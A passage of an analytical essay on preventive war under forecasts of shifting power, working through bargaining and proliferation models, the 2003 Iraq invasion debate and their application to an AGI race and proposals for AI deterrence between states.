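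Suppose there are three periods, and both sides know from the start that the declining state's chance of winning a war is 0.8 in the first, 0.75 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The first drop is small. War in the first period would be worth 2.1 to the declining state and war in the second would be worth 1.3, so the rising state can keep the peace in the first period by conceding 0.8 of the prize. In the second period, just before the large drop, war is worth 1.3 and the best possible peace is worth 1.2, so the declining state attacks.

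The rising state knows that war is coming but still prefers to delay it by making concessions. It gets 0.5 if it concedes now and fights later, compared with 0.3 if it fights at once, because a later war destroys less. No sudden bad news precedes the war. Both states have the same perfect forecast throughout, and the war comes just before the steepest part of the decline.

### Watching a weapons programme

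Real governments rarely have a timetable of their rival's growth and must infer one from what they can see. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe modelled a strong state that watches a weaker one trying to build nuclear weapons. The bomb would shift power towards the weaker state, which would then demand better terms. Coe's 2012 dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, contains an earlier version of the model.

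In each period the strong state either attacks or offers the weaker one a share of what they are disputing. If there is no war, the weaker state works on its weapons programme. It has to clear two technical hurdles, and the time each takes depends partly on luck. The strong state learns only occasionally which stage the programme has reached, but everyone will know once the weapons exist.

If the strong state knows that only the second hurdle remains, it compares the chance of losing ground in the coming period with the benefit of one more period of peace. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.9 now and would be 0.5 against a nuclear rival, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 per period, and each period is worth 95 per cent of the one before. In the model, the strong state then attacks immediately if the programme's chance of success in the coming period is above about 2.6 per cent.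 A programme that still faces both hurdles, with a one-in-ten chance of clearing each, would have only a 1 per cent chance of clearing both in that period. Waiting therefore carries little risk at that stage, and the strong state usually delays its attack until success is near.

In the second route to war, the strong state may eventually attack on suspicion alone, because each period without news makes it more likely that the programme has secretly moved on to its second stage. If the programme has a 0.3 chance of clearing the first hurdle in each period and a 0.1 chance of clearing the second, the strong state should put the chance that the programme is in its second stage at 28 per cent after one period without news and 77 per cent after five. If the second hurdle is easier than the first, say with a chance of 0.5, the estimate never rises above 43 per cent, because a programme that had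 cleared the first hurdle would probably have produced a bomb by now.

A war that begins on suspicion may be a mistake, in which the strong state is right that its rival wants the bomb but wrong about how close it is. Bas and Coe found that better monitoring reduces such mistakes but generally makes war more likely overall, because the strong state more often catches a programme that really is advanced. The general claim relies partly on numerical simulations, but a special case is easy to calculate. In this case, the strong state attacks only on definite evidence, and the rival has a 0.3 chance of clearing the second hurdle in each period. If the strong state has a 0.2 chance of learning the programme's stage in each period, war eventually follows 32 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 0.6, the figure is 58 per cent.

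If the strong state is impatient, better monitoring instead makes war less likely. Suppose it attacks after a single period without news, and both hurdles fall with a chance of 0.3. The same improvement in monitoring then lowers the chance of war from about 90 per cent to about 84, because reassuring reports now arrive in time to stop some attacks. In the waiting model, too, better information makes a patient state more likely to attack and an alarmed one less likely.

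### How often attacks followed a close estimate

Bas and Coe also tested whether attacks follow estimates that a programme is near success, meaning that the lower end of the estimate's most likely range was four years or less. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of the published results, gives the likelihood of a preventive attack as about 6 per cent when success was estimated to be less than four years away and 1.9 per cent when it was further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the first case.

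This is what the last-moment argument predicts, but there is reason for caution. The summary describes 219 cases, and with rates this low the comparison can rest on only a few attacks. About 94 per cent of the close estimates led to no attack. For example, Bas and Coe assume that Israel thought Pakistan was close to a bomb in 1979 and that the Soviet Union thought the same of South Africa after 1976, but neither country attacked.

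The test also measures how near governments thought the danger was, not how sure they were of the date. An estimate of two to four years and an estimate of two to fifteen would both count as near. Among potential attackers, Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the United States, so they often had to use American estimates for what Israel or another government believed. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a University of Kentucky study, identifies this as a general difficulty, because the theory is about what leaders expect and most data record only how power actually changed.

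Two of the best-known strikes fit the argument badly, at least as Bas and Coe code them. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Coe's dissertation had presented both as attacks on programmes that had reached a dangerous stage. Bas and Coe's later data place both programmes in the first stage, because neither country had finished building a suitable reactor. They also assume that no potential attacker thought either programme was close to success. Israel did not wait until a bomb was imminent in either case, and it may have thought that its last good chance to strike would come years before the weapon was ready.

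### When the rival also knows the date

A rival that expects an attack at the end of year 10 has a strong reason to make it useless before then by hardening, hiding or spreading out the targets. Suppose this work takes six years. The window then closes when the work is done, even if the forecast of year 10 was exactly right about when the rival would otherwise become too strong. The declining state must strike by the end of year 6, and gets only 0.12 from the years of peace instead of 0.20.

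The rival can also foresee the new date and try to finish in five years, then in four. The deadline keeps getting earlier until the rival can't work any faster or decides that going faster isn't worth it. If it can finish in three years, the last moment comes at the end of year 3, and peace lasts three years instead of the ten that the forecast seemed to imply.

If the declining state can see this work begin and can strike before it ends, starting the work provokes the attack that the rival hoped to survive. The rival therefore has a strong incentive to prepare in secret. Working faster on the weapon itself may not help either. Bas and Coe found that, except for small improvements, making the weapon easier to build generally makes a programme less likely to succeed, because the strong state attacks so much sooner.

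If the rival does hide its preparations, the declining state may still have a sharp forecast of its rival's growth, but it no longer knows when a strike will stop working. The known-date model assumes it knows that date. A state that is unsure of the date has to leave a margin, because it loses only 0.02 by striking a year early but 0.30 by missing the window.

Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, an essay on Iran's nuclear programme, describes the same problem in practice. A government cannot wait until its opponent tests a bomb, since a failed attack would then risk a nuclear response. It could wait until the opponent is weeks or months from having enough material for a weapon, but timing that attack would require intelligence with no uncertainty, which few governments have had. When Bas and Coe coded American estimates of North Korea's programme between 1995 and 2006, they found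 no period in which the United States thought North Korea was near success. By 2001 American officials believed that North Korea had already obtained nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s, which would mean that the chance to strike before it was armed had passed years before Washington knew.

A sharp forecast delays an attack until the last moment only if the declining state can see that moment coming and the rival can't change it. If the rival can change it, a state that trusts the forecast may attack years before the forecast date, or wait until then and find it is too late.

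### What can change before the deadline

The known-date model also assumes that nothing important happens for ten years except the approach of the deadline. This is hard to believe, because governments fall, rivals become partners, and some forecasts turn out to be wrong. The cases Betts described, in which Stalin died and Mao became a tacit ally, took longer than a few months but much less than a generation.

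Suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a deal or a change of circumstances removes the danger for good. A state that waits ten years has a 35 per cent chance of reaching the eve with the danger still present. If the date is two years away, that chance is 81 per cent. Even if the yearly chance of the danger ending is only one in twenty, a ten-year wait leaves a 60 per cent chance of a strike. The original model puts the chance of a strike at 100 per cent however distant the date is, so even a modest chance that diplomacy succeeds changes its main result. It also makes a strong case against attacking early, because an attack today gives up every chance that the danger will end without one.

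The deadline may also move later. Bas and Coe cite sources suggesting that, from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of a weapon. They tentatively assume that one or both seriously considered an attack in 2003 and again in 2005. New developments in 2005 apparently led the United States to push its estimate to 2010 at the earliest. A government that had treated its first estimate as a firm deadline would have gone to war over a date its own analysts were about to change.

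But some of the years before a deadline are better for diplomacy than others. In a later paper on nuclear negotiations, Bas and Coe argue that the two sides are most likely to reach a deal early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success, but not in between. The threat behind a late deal is immediate conflict rather than sanctions, but the deal must also offer the weapons-seeking state more. If that state expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early deal and keep building.

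A known date could encourage this behaviour because the rival would know when its bargaining position will be strongest. Talks might then drift for most of the ten years and become serious only near the end, when a failed negotiation would leave almost no time for another. The one-in-ten chance per year would then be too high in the middle years. It may also be too low at the end, since Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one, and the threat of conflict is most believable when the declining state is about to lose its last chance to strike.

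## The case that a vague forecast is more dangerous

A sharp forecast can let a declining state put off an attack until the last moment. Some theorists and analysts conclude that a vague forecast is more dangerous, because an unsure state may strike years too early, or strike a rival that was never going to rise.

### A window that could close in any year

To show this, the known-date model needs only one change, which is that the state no longer knows when its window will close. The payoffs are still 0.02 for each year of peace and a loss of 0.30 if the window closes before a strike. Each year the state must consider the closing hazard, which is the chance that a window still open will close in the coming year. Waiting adds 0.02 and risks 0.30, so waiting is better only while 0.30 times the hazard is below 0.02. The state strikes once the hazard passes about 6.7 per cent a year.

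The three forecasts below all put the closing date ten years away on average. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| Forecast of the closing date | What the state does | Chance that it strikes | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, for certain | Strikes at the end of year 10 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Any time in the next 20 years, all equally likely | Strikes at the end of year 5 if it still can | 75% | 0.01 |
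| A 10% chance every year | Strikes at once | 100% | 0 |

With the evenly spread forecast, the hazard starts at 5 per cent and climbs, because each year the window stays open leaves fewer years in which it can close. After five years the hazard reaches the threshold of one in fifteen. By then there is a 25 per cent chance that the window has closed and the state has lost its 0.30. If the window is still open, the state strikes, on average seven and a half years before the window would have closed.

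Never striking is worth −0.10 under all three forecasts, since the state would get ten years of peace on average and then take the loss. The forecasts are therefore equally alarming and differ only in precision. If the state with the evenly spread forecast learned the exact date, it would gain almost 0.19, and both countries would get several more years of peace on average.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, describe a conflict that resembles the case in the last row of the table. In the early 19th century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast of New Zealand. Other tribes would get guns when a ship landed near them, and nobody could predict the landings. The armed tribes attacked the unarmed ones to their south, in wars that lasted almost 30 years and by some estimates cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe interpret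 the attacks as preventive, because the armed tribes expected to lose their advantage soon. Their evidence is circumstantial. Muskets made raids easier, potatoes fed raiders on long journeys, and some of the tribes were old enemies, so the northerners might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly.

### Where vagueness keeps the peace

Suppose instead that the hazard is a constant 5 per cent. Waiting a year risks 0.015 to gain 0.02. The state faces the same choice every year, so it never strikes, which is worth 0.10.

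With a constant 5 per cent hazard, the window closes in 20 years on average, and the state never strikes. A state that knew the date was exactly 20 years away would strike at the end of year 20. If it thought the window equally likely to close at any time in the next 40 years, which also averages 20, it would wait 25 years to strike, and there is a 62.5 per cent chance that the window would close first. The chance of a strike therefore falls from 100 per cent to 37.5 and then to zero as the forecast becomes vaguer. In this model, vagueness brings war forward when the average date is less than 15 years away and can prevent war altogether when it is further off, because 15 years of peace are worth exactly the 0.30 that the state would lose.

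The 6.7 per cent rule also assumes that the hazard will not fall. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 20 per cent hazard each year, or a slow one, with 2 per cent. The hazard today is 11 per cent, so under the rule the state should strike. But every quiet year makes the slow path more likely, and after six years the hazard has fallen to about 6 per cent. The average closing date is 27.5 years away, and never striking is worth 0.25. A state that looked only at the coming year would start a war it had good reason to avoid. This kind of forecast suits a technology that will either arrive soon or meet an obstacle that delays it for decades.

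The size of the potential loss matters more when the date is vague. If the loss were 0.60 instead of 0.30, a state that knew the window would close in year 10 would still strike in year 10. But the threshold for a state that did not know the date would fall to 3.3 per cent, so it would attack immediately at a constant 5 per cent hazard, a hazard at which it would wait if the loss were 0.30.

Bas and Coe's model also supports the peaceful side of this result. In the earlier nuclear example, the strong state attacks once its rival's chance of success passes about 2.6 per cent per period. If the weapon cut the strong state's chance of winning to 0.7 instead of 0.5, that threshold would be about 7.9 per cent. When a technology is hard to master and the rival hides its progress, the strong state has to spread its forecast over many years, so the chance in any one year is low and rises slowly.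 The strong state may then never feel an urgent need to attack.

They suggest that this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence expected a Soviet atomic test by about 1953 and was surprised when it came in 1949. They concede that the expected cost of a war may be enough by itself to explain why the United States did not attack.

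### A rival that may be arming in secret

The unknown-date model assumes that the rival will rise and leaves only the date uncertain. A government may also be unsure whether its rival has decided to arm. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) built a theory of preventive war on this uncertainty. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, although theorists usually treat economic growth as the danger. As Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but both chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and Washington never considered them a security threat. Iran's economy was not catching up with America's, yet a decision to build the bomb would have made Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

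Because investing in weapons is a choice, a rival can try to deter it. Weapons also take time to build, so the rival can attack before they are ready. Debs and Monteiro (2013) give the formal conditions and proofs in an online appendix. In the two-period version of their model, the rising state decides whether to invest in weapons that will be ready in the next period. If it does, the declining state detects the programme with some probability. There are no false alarms. The declining state then either attacks or proposes a division of what the two are disputing.

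Suppose that the rising state loses 0.15 by arming but would then take 0.40 from the declining state in the next period, and that attacking would leave the declining state 0.20 worse off than peace. A declining state that detects a programme attacks, because it would rather lose 0.20 than 0.40. The rising state has then lost 0.15 and gained nothing. If the declining state always detects programmes, the rising state never starts one, and there is no war however large the shift would have been. The threat of attack prevents the shift here, whereas in the two-period model of the commitment problem power shifted whatever either side did.

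The declining state can keep the peace without detecting every programme. The rising state will arm only if its chance of escaping notice, multiplied by 0.40, is greater than 0.15, so detecting programmes at least 62.5 per cent of the time is enough.

Below that rate, neither state can settle on a fixed policy. If the declining state always trusted a rival that looked innocent, the rival would arm in secret. If it always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by arming, and the attacks would serve no purpose. In equilibrium the rival arms some of the time, and the declining state sometimes attacks without seeing any evidence of arming.

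| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a rival that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 58% | 40% |
| 40% | 63% | 53% | 26% |
| 60% | 71% | 46% | 4% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | – |

Debs and Monteiro call a war "mistaken" if the rival was not arming. The declining state starts such a war knowing that it may be wrong. In the first three rows, a state that has detected nothing still puts the chance of a secret programme at one half, so half of its attacks without evidence are mistaken.

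Debs and Monteiro prove the general result that better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars a smaller share of the total, including in a version of their model with no final period. In the example, the improvement is modest until detection passes the threshold, when war disappears. In Bas and Coe's later model of nuclear programmes, by contrast, better monitoring generally makes war more likely. The weaker state in that model works on the bomb whenever there is peace, so monitoring mostly helps the strong state decide when to attack, whereas the rival in Debs and Monteiro's model can choose not to start. Whether clearer information prevents a war may therefore depend on whether it arrives before the rival has committed itself.

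### Iraq in 2003

In the blog post *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro use their theory to argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which would have made Saddam Hussein safe from any outside attempt to remove him. After the easy victory of 1991, American leaders expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to cost far less than deterring a nuclear one. But they couldn't tell whether Iraq had a weapons programme. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their results were ambiguous. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them.

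For years before it invaded Iraq in 2003, the United States had suspected that Iraq was violating the 1991 ceasefire, and it had responded with occasional air strikes. Debs and Monteiro explain the timing of the invasion by the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which made American leaders doubt that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time and fear that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. On this account, the forecast became more alarming and less trustworthy at the same time, so the case cannot show how much of the decision to invade was due to vagueness.

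A comparison with North Korea suggests that the likely damage from a war matters too. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but its conventional weapons could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies, and a bomb would have changed relatively little because the United States already had few military options against it. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a preventive war there made no sense, even though the threat was more real.

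David Lake, a political scientist whose account of the war they had criticised, replied on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. He questioned whether there was any uncertainty, since nearly everyone, and certainly everyone in the Bush administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If Lake is right, the forecast was precise but wrong. The Iraq case would then show that a government can feel certain without good information, and that mistaken certainty removes the reason to wait for inspectors, but it would not be evidence that vagueness causes war.

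Lake also found it puzzling that Saddam did so little to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction. He thought Saddam wanted Iran and Iraq's restive Shia majority to believe he might have them. Debs and Monteiro answered that Saddam had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so this could not be the main reason the invasion happened.

William Spaniel, then a doctoral student, raised a different objection. By mid-February 2003, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam had begun to cooperate. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later wrote that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in submitting material and finding people for him to interview. Spaniel argued that if doubt about the weapons had caused the war, the United States would have started to negotiate then, but it pressed ahead.

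He argues more broadly that a declining state can usually make concessions that keep its rival from arming, and that inspections reduce the concessions needed by closing off the easiest places to build weapons. In the example above, the rival gains 0.40 by arming at a cost of 0.15, so the declining state would have to concede roughly 0.25 to remove the incentive to arm. It would lose only 0.20 by attacking. If inspections raised the cost of arming to 0.25, the necessary concession would fall to about 0.15, and the declining state would do better to concede than to attack.

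Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports to the United Nations were ambiguous right up to the invasion. They added that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it might have gone to war because it doubted it would detect a future one. This explains why a few more weeks of inspections did not seem worth waiting for, since no inspection could settle what Iraq would do years later. But the explanation is hard to test, because the same doubt applies to any hostile state that could build weapons in secret. The choice of Iraq then depends much less on how vague the forecast was than on the losses American leaders expected from a war and the damage they expected from an Iraqi bomb.

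### Planning for the worst

Debs and Monteiro also call the invasion the clearest application of the "one per cent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which required the United States to treat unlikely but very damaging events as if they were certain. The doctrine turns a very vague forecast into a precise one by ignoring the good outcomes.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a more careful rule for people who cannot settle on a single probability. Such a person keeps a set of plausible probabilities, works out each option's lowest expected value across that set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

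Suppose a declining state knows only that the closing hazard is constant and somewhere between 2 and 10 per cent. If it were sure the hazard was 6 per cent, the midpoint, it would never strike. But under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it judges waiting by the 10 per cent case, in which every year of delay loses more than it gains, so it strikes at once. Two states with the same central estimate can make opposite choices because one is less sure of it.

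But the outcome of a strike is uncertain too. If a strike could be worth anything from −0.15 to 0.15, a state that judges it by its worst case values it at −0.15. Never striking is worth −0.10 even at a 10 per cent hazard, so the same cautious state now waits. A worst-case rule leads to war only when a government applies it to the rival's rise but not to the war itself. Lake accused the Bush administration of something very similar, saying that it measured success by the removal of Saddam and did not consider the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing Iraq afterwards.

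The one per cent doctrine is harder to defend, because it replaces a small probability with certainty. In the waiting model, a state that puts the chance of a real rise at 1 per cent gets 0.694 by waiting, even if it will learn nothing in time, and 0.40 by striking. A state that treats the 1 per cent as certain strikes anyway. A 1 per cent chance can sometimes justify an attack without the doctrine. In the unknown-date model, a yearly hazard of 1 per cent is enough if the state would lose more than 2, the value of a hundred years of peace, when the window closed. Leaders might believe this about a rival that was about to gain permanent control over them. But the war would then be due to the size of the expected loss, and a state that knew the hazard was exactly 1 per cent would strike too.

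### The years before AGI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on when competition over AI is most dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the volume in September 2025. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone". In that period, governments know that a transformative technology may be coming but are deeply unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them.

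Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive, it assumes the worst and makes preparations of its own, which alarm the rival in turn. Each side may come to fear that if it waits, it will face a stronger opponent, and striking early can become rational. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were also very unsure of each other. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because much of the progress is in data, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and the leading companies do not necessarily follow their governments' timetables.

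She therefore argues that a fast and transparent race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. AGI might itself reduce misunderstanding by simulating how a sanction or a blockade would play out, and rival governments could agree on common methods for such simulations without sharing their systems. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off, though systems with some of its properties may come sooner. She also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can follow progress through published evaluations, the scale of computing and what developers disclose about their models.

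The dates in this argument do not fit well with the danger it describes. If a declining state thought its window would close between 15 and 30 years from now, with all dates equally likely, the hazard would be zero for the first 15 years. In the unknown-date model, the state would stay at peace until the range began and only then strike. A government that believed Kreps's forecast would have little reason to attack during most of the period she considers the most dangerous. The danger is much greater if leaders think AGI might come at any time. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A government trying to reconcile the two chapters would have the dangerous kind of vague forecast, one with a high hazard in the early years.

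Moving faster brings the date closer as well as making it clearer. In the model, a state that knows its window will close in exactly five years strikes at the end of year 5. So does a state that thinks its window is equally likely to close at any time in the next 20 years. The state that knows the date is better off, because it avoids the 25 per cent chance of missing its window, but peace lasts no longer. Transparency without the extra speed would do more to prevent an early strike. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

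Kreps anticipates the objections that shared AI systems could spread the same mistaken assumptions among all the governments using them, and that errors could build up along a chain of decisions. She also accepts that a state that opens its programme while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for her proposal. The ambiguous period is dangerous largely because rivals can't see each other's progress, and a safer race requires them to see a good deal of it. She suggests building transparency in small, verifiable steps, for instance by tracking computing and energy use.

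### Secret programmes and shared ignorance

Most of the theory behind this position concerns private information, such as what Saddam knew about his own weapons programmes. But much of the uncertainty about AI is shared, because developers do not know when their systems will reach AGI or how AGI would affect a war.

In Debs and Monteiro's theory, mistaken wars depend on secrecy, but inspectors cannot learn what a rival's own engineers don't know. Their explanation also starts from doubt about whether a rival has a programme, whereas the United States and China both develop AI openly. It could still apply to a secret military project or to a breakthrough that a laboratory keeps to itself. The part of their theory that explains peace is harder to apply to AI. Kocher thought that the United States could deter China from building a navy with global reach, because such a navy would be easy to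 see and would take decades to build. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects would need similar warning, but progress in AI may be much less visible.

The unknown-date model applies equally well when neither state knows the closing date. The declining state faces the same hazard whether or not its rival knows the date, so a near but uncertain date favours an early strike in both cases. The result still reverses if the average date is far enough away or if the state expects the hazard to fall.

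War is less likely when neither state knows which of them will benefit from a shift in power. Bas and Coe consider two states that are both trying to get a new weapon. Suppose they are evenly matched, and being the only one with the weapon would raise either side's chance of winning a war to 0.9. If both have the same chance of getting it, the expected shift in power is zero and neither attacks. If one has a 0.3 chance of getting it in the coming period and the other has a 0.1 chance, the slower state expects its chance of winning to fall by about 8 percentage points. With the same war costs and patience as in the nuclear example, it attacks. If nobody could tell which state was ahead, each would again expect no shift on average, and neither would attack.

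Bas and Coe argue that states with little idea what the next technology will be should expect it to be unimportant, because technologies that transform warfare are rare. This is less reassuring for AI because, although governments may not know what AGI would do, some of their advisers already tell them it would be decisive. They accept that the danger is much greater when states can see that the next technology will be consequential, even before anyone has it. Their example is the 1967 war, in which, according to one disputed line of research, Israel attacked Egypt partly because it feared an attack on its own unfinished nuclear programme.

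Worst-case thinking can also arise when neither side has private information. It may be most likely when both sides are equally ignorant, because they have no agreed odds to use in place of their fears.

Kreps's pre-AGI zone combines both kinds of uncertainty, and a faster race would resolve only one of them. Once AGI exists, everyone knows roughly when it became possible, but governments may still not know what a rival intends to do with it. The balance between the two can also change. Today, rival laboratories may be almost equally unsure how close they are to AGI. If one found that its systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly, it would know something that foreign governments did not and might have good reason to keep quiet. Those governments would then face the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe, possibly just as their chance to act was ending.

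## The case that a foreseen shift can be deterred or negotiated

Much of the danger in a vague forecast comes from surprise and suspicion. When two states both foresee a power shift and roughly agree on its size and date, they have time to prepare. The declining state can obtain concessions in advance, the rising state can slow its growth or share the gains, and each can warn the other about what it would not tolerate. On this view, a precise forecast helps keep the peace as long as both sides accept it.

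### Demands that keep pace with power

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow challenged the idea that a rising state stores up grievances until it is strong enough to fight over them. They argued that a state should press for change whenever it expects to gain by doing so. If everyone anticipates the shift, other states grant the rising state's demands as it grows, and grievances don't build up and cause a major war. They also saw nothing special about the moment when the rising state catches up, because a predictable rise to 70 per cent of the declining state's capabilities should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent.

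The longer bargaining model, in which war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every remaining period, shows how this could work. In a five-period example, both states know that the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 5 percentage points from each period to the next. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Period | Declining state's chance of winning | Value of war to it from then on | Share of the prize that keeps the peace |
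|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The declining state gives up another tenth of the prize each period and would never do better by fighting. The rising state gets 1.5 over the five periods, instead of the 0.5 it would get from a war at the start.

If the whole fall from 0.80 to 0.60 comes between the first period and the second, war at the start is still worth 3.5 to the declining state, but peace is worth at most 3.0, even if the rising state concedes the entire first prize. The declining state therefore attacks, although the forecast is still perfect and the final balance of power is the same as before. In the first period, the rising state can compensate its rival for a drop of at most 7.5 percentage points. This is the commitment problem, which Fearon set out three years after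 Kim and Morrow's article.

Whether the two states agree on the forecast matters more than how precise it is. If the rising state thought its rival's chance of winning would fall by only 2.5 points a period, it would offer 0.8 in the first period instead of 0.9, and the declining state, expecting a larger fall, would fight. Two states that shared a vague forecast with the right average would still agree on 0.9. Precision helps mainly because two precise forecasts that are both roughly right cannot be far apart.

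In Kim and Morrow's model, wars happen because the two sides judge the changing risks differently, and the shift in power alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Over typical values, the rising state is readier to fight if it likes taking risks, is unhappy with the present settlement or expects small losses from war. Kim and Morrow also argued that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia, and the Second World War as a war between Germany and Poland. Both grew when other powers joined in, which leaders find hard to predict. Two states could therefore agree about how power will shift and still start a war that neither would have chosen if they had foreseen its size.

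### A rising state that slows its own growth

Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that a state that fears an attack has good reason to limit its gains to a level its rival would accept. Most accounts of preventive war instead assume that the rising state does nothing to limit its growth. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, lists a 2011 model by Thomas Chadefaux among those in which states peacefully negotiate away a large shift in power.

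In the two-period model, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If the rising state can slow its growth so that the chance falls only to 0.6, it can keep the peace by conceding all of today's prize. It then gets 0.5 in total, compared with 0.3 from war. The rising state could get the same result by letting its growth continue but handing over a fifth of tomorrow's prize today, in a form it could not take back.

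The declining state must be able to verify either measure. Otherwise it has no reason to trust a slowdown, because the rising state could secretly resume its growth and get 0.6 tomorrow instead of 0.5.

Fuerst compared three ways for a rising state to reassure its rival. Spending money only to prove good faith had no strategic value in the models. Promises that carry a political penalty if broken did work, as did measures that directly limit the rising state's gain in power. Both reduce the commitment problem, which revealing the state's intentions alone would not do.

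The outcome depends mostly on how large the shift is compared with what the declining state would lose by attacking. When the shift is relatively small, the declining state would not attack, so the rising state has no need to reassure it and may even use threats to get more concessions. A forecast that both sides share can therefore help the rising state coerce its rival, because it shows how much the rising state can demand without provoking an attack.

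Fuerst's three case studies ended in reassurance, exploitation and preventive war. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany feared preventive action and reassured France through the European Coal and Steel Community, the planned European Defence Community and finally an arrangement within NATO and the Western European Union, which encouraged France to accept limited German rearmament. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany exploited France's unwillingness to act by remilitarising the Rhineland and annexing the Sudetenland. Before 1956, Egypt was unwilling to reassure Israel, largely for domestic reasons, and Israel attacked in the Sinai that year. Fuerst concludes from the models that reassurance is common and effective, but three cases cannot show how often it succeeds.

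Slowing down also makes the rising state less prosperous. Suppose it loses 0.05 in prosperity for every 10 points of growth it gives up, and peace is worth 0.2 more to it than war. It would then give up at most 40 points. If unrestrained growth would cut its rival's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.1, it would have to give up 50 to avert a strike, and it would rather risk a war. To slow down, a government must also control whatever drives its growth. It can halt its own weapons programme, but Patell and Guest point out that private companies, rather than the US government, currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI in the United States.

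### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that will not slow down by choice may do so under threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. Such sabotage would be a preventive strike, though often a limited one. The paper argues that this is already the default, because large AI projects are hard to protect. States can benefit from it without a long treaty negotiation, as long as they share an understanding of their situation. The likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, as mutual assured destruction once restrained the nuclear arms race.

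Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to keep this balance stable. Each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a wider war. Rivals need inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and automated inspectors might one day report whether a project follows the rules without revealing anything else about it. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept each superpower vulnerable.

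Deterring or negotiating over a foreseen shift requires visible progress and a threshold that both sides recognise. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes as its main candidate "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Better detection would also help to prevent war in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state never starts a programme that it expects its rival to notice.

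Critics doubt that governments could agree on such a threshold. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to act. Each side would watch the other's progress with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous signs. He also argues that neither country could destroy the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that even self-improving AI is a fuzzy threshold, and that the leading state could expand its computing power so gradually that no single step provoked a response.

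Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Rivals could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if those failed, a mild early response would show that one side had crossed a line. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

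Suppose the leading state can take up to 20 steps in developing its AI. It gains 0.02 from each step and loses 0.30 if it crosses its rival's line.

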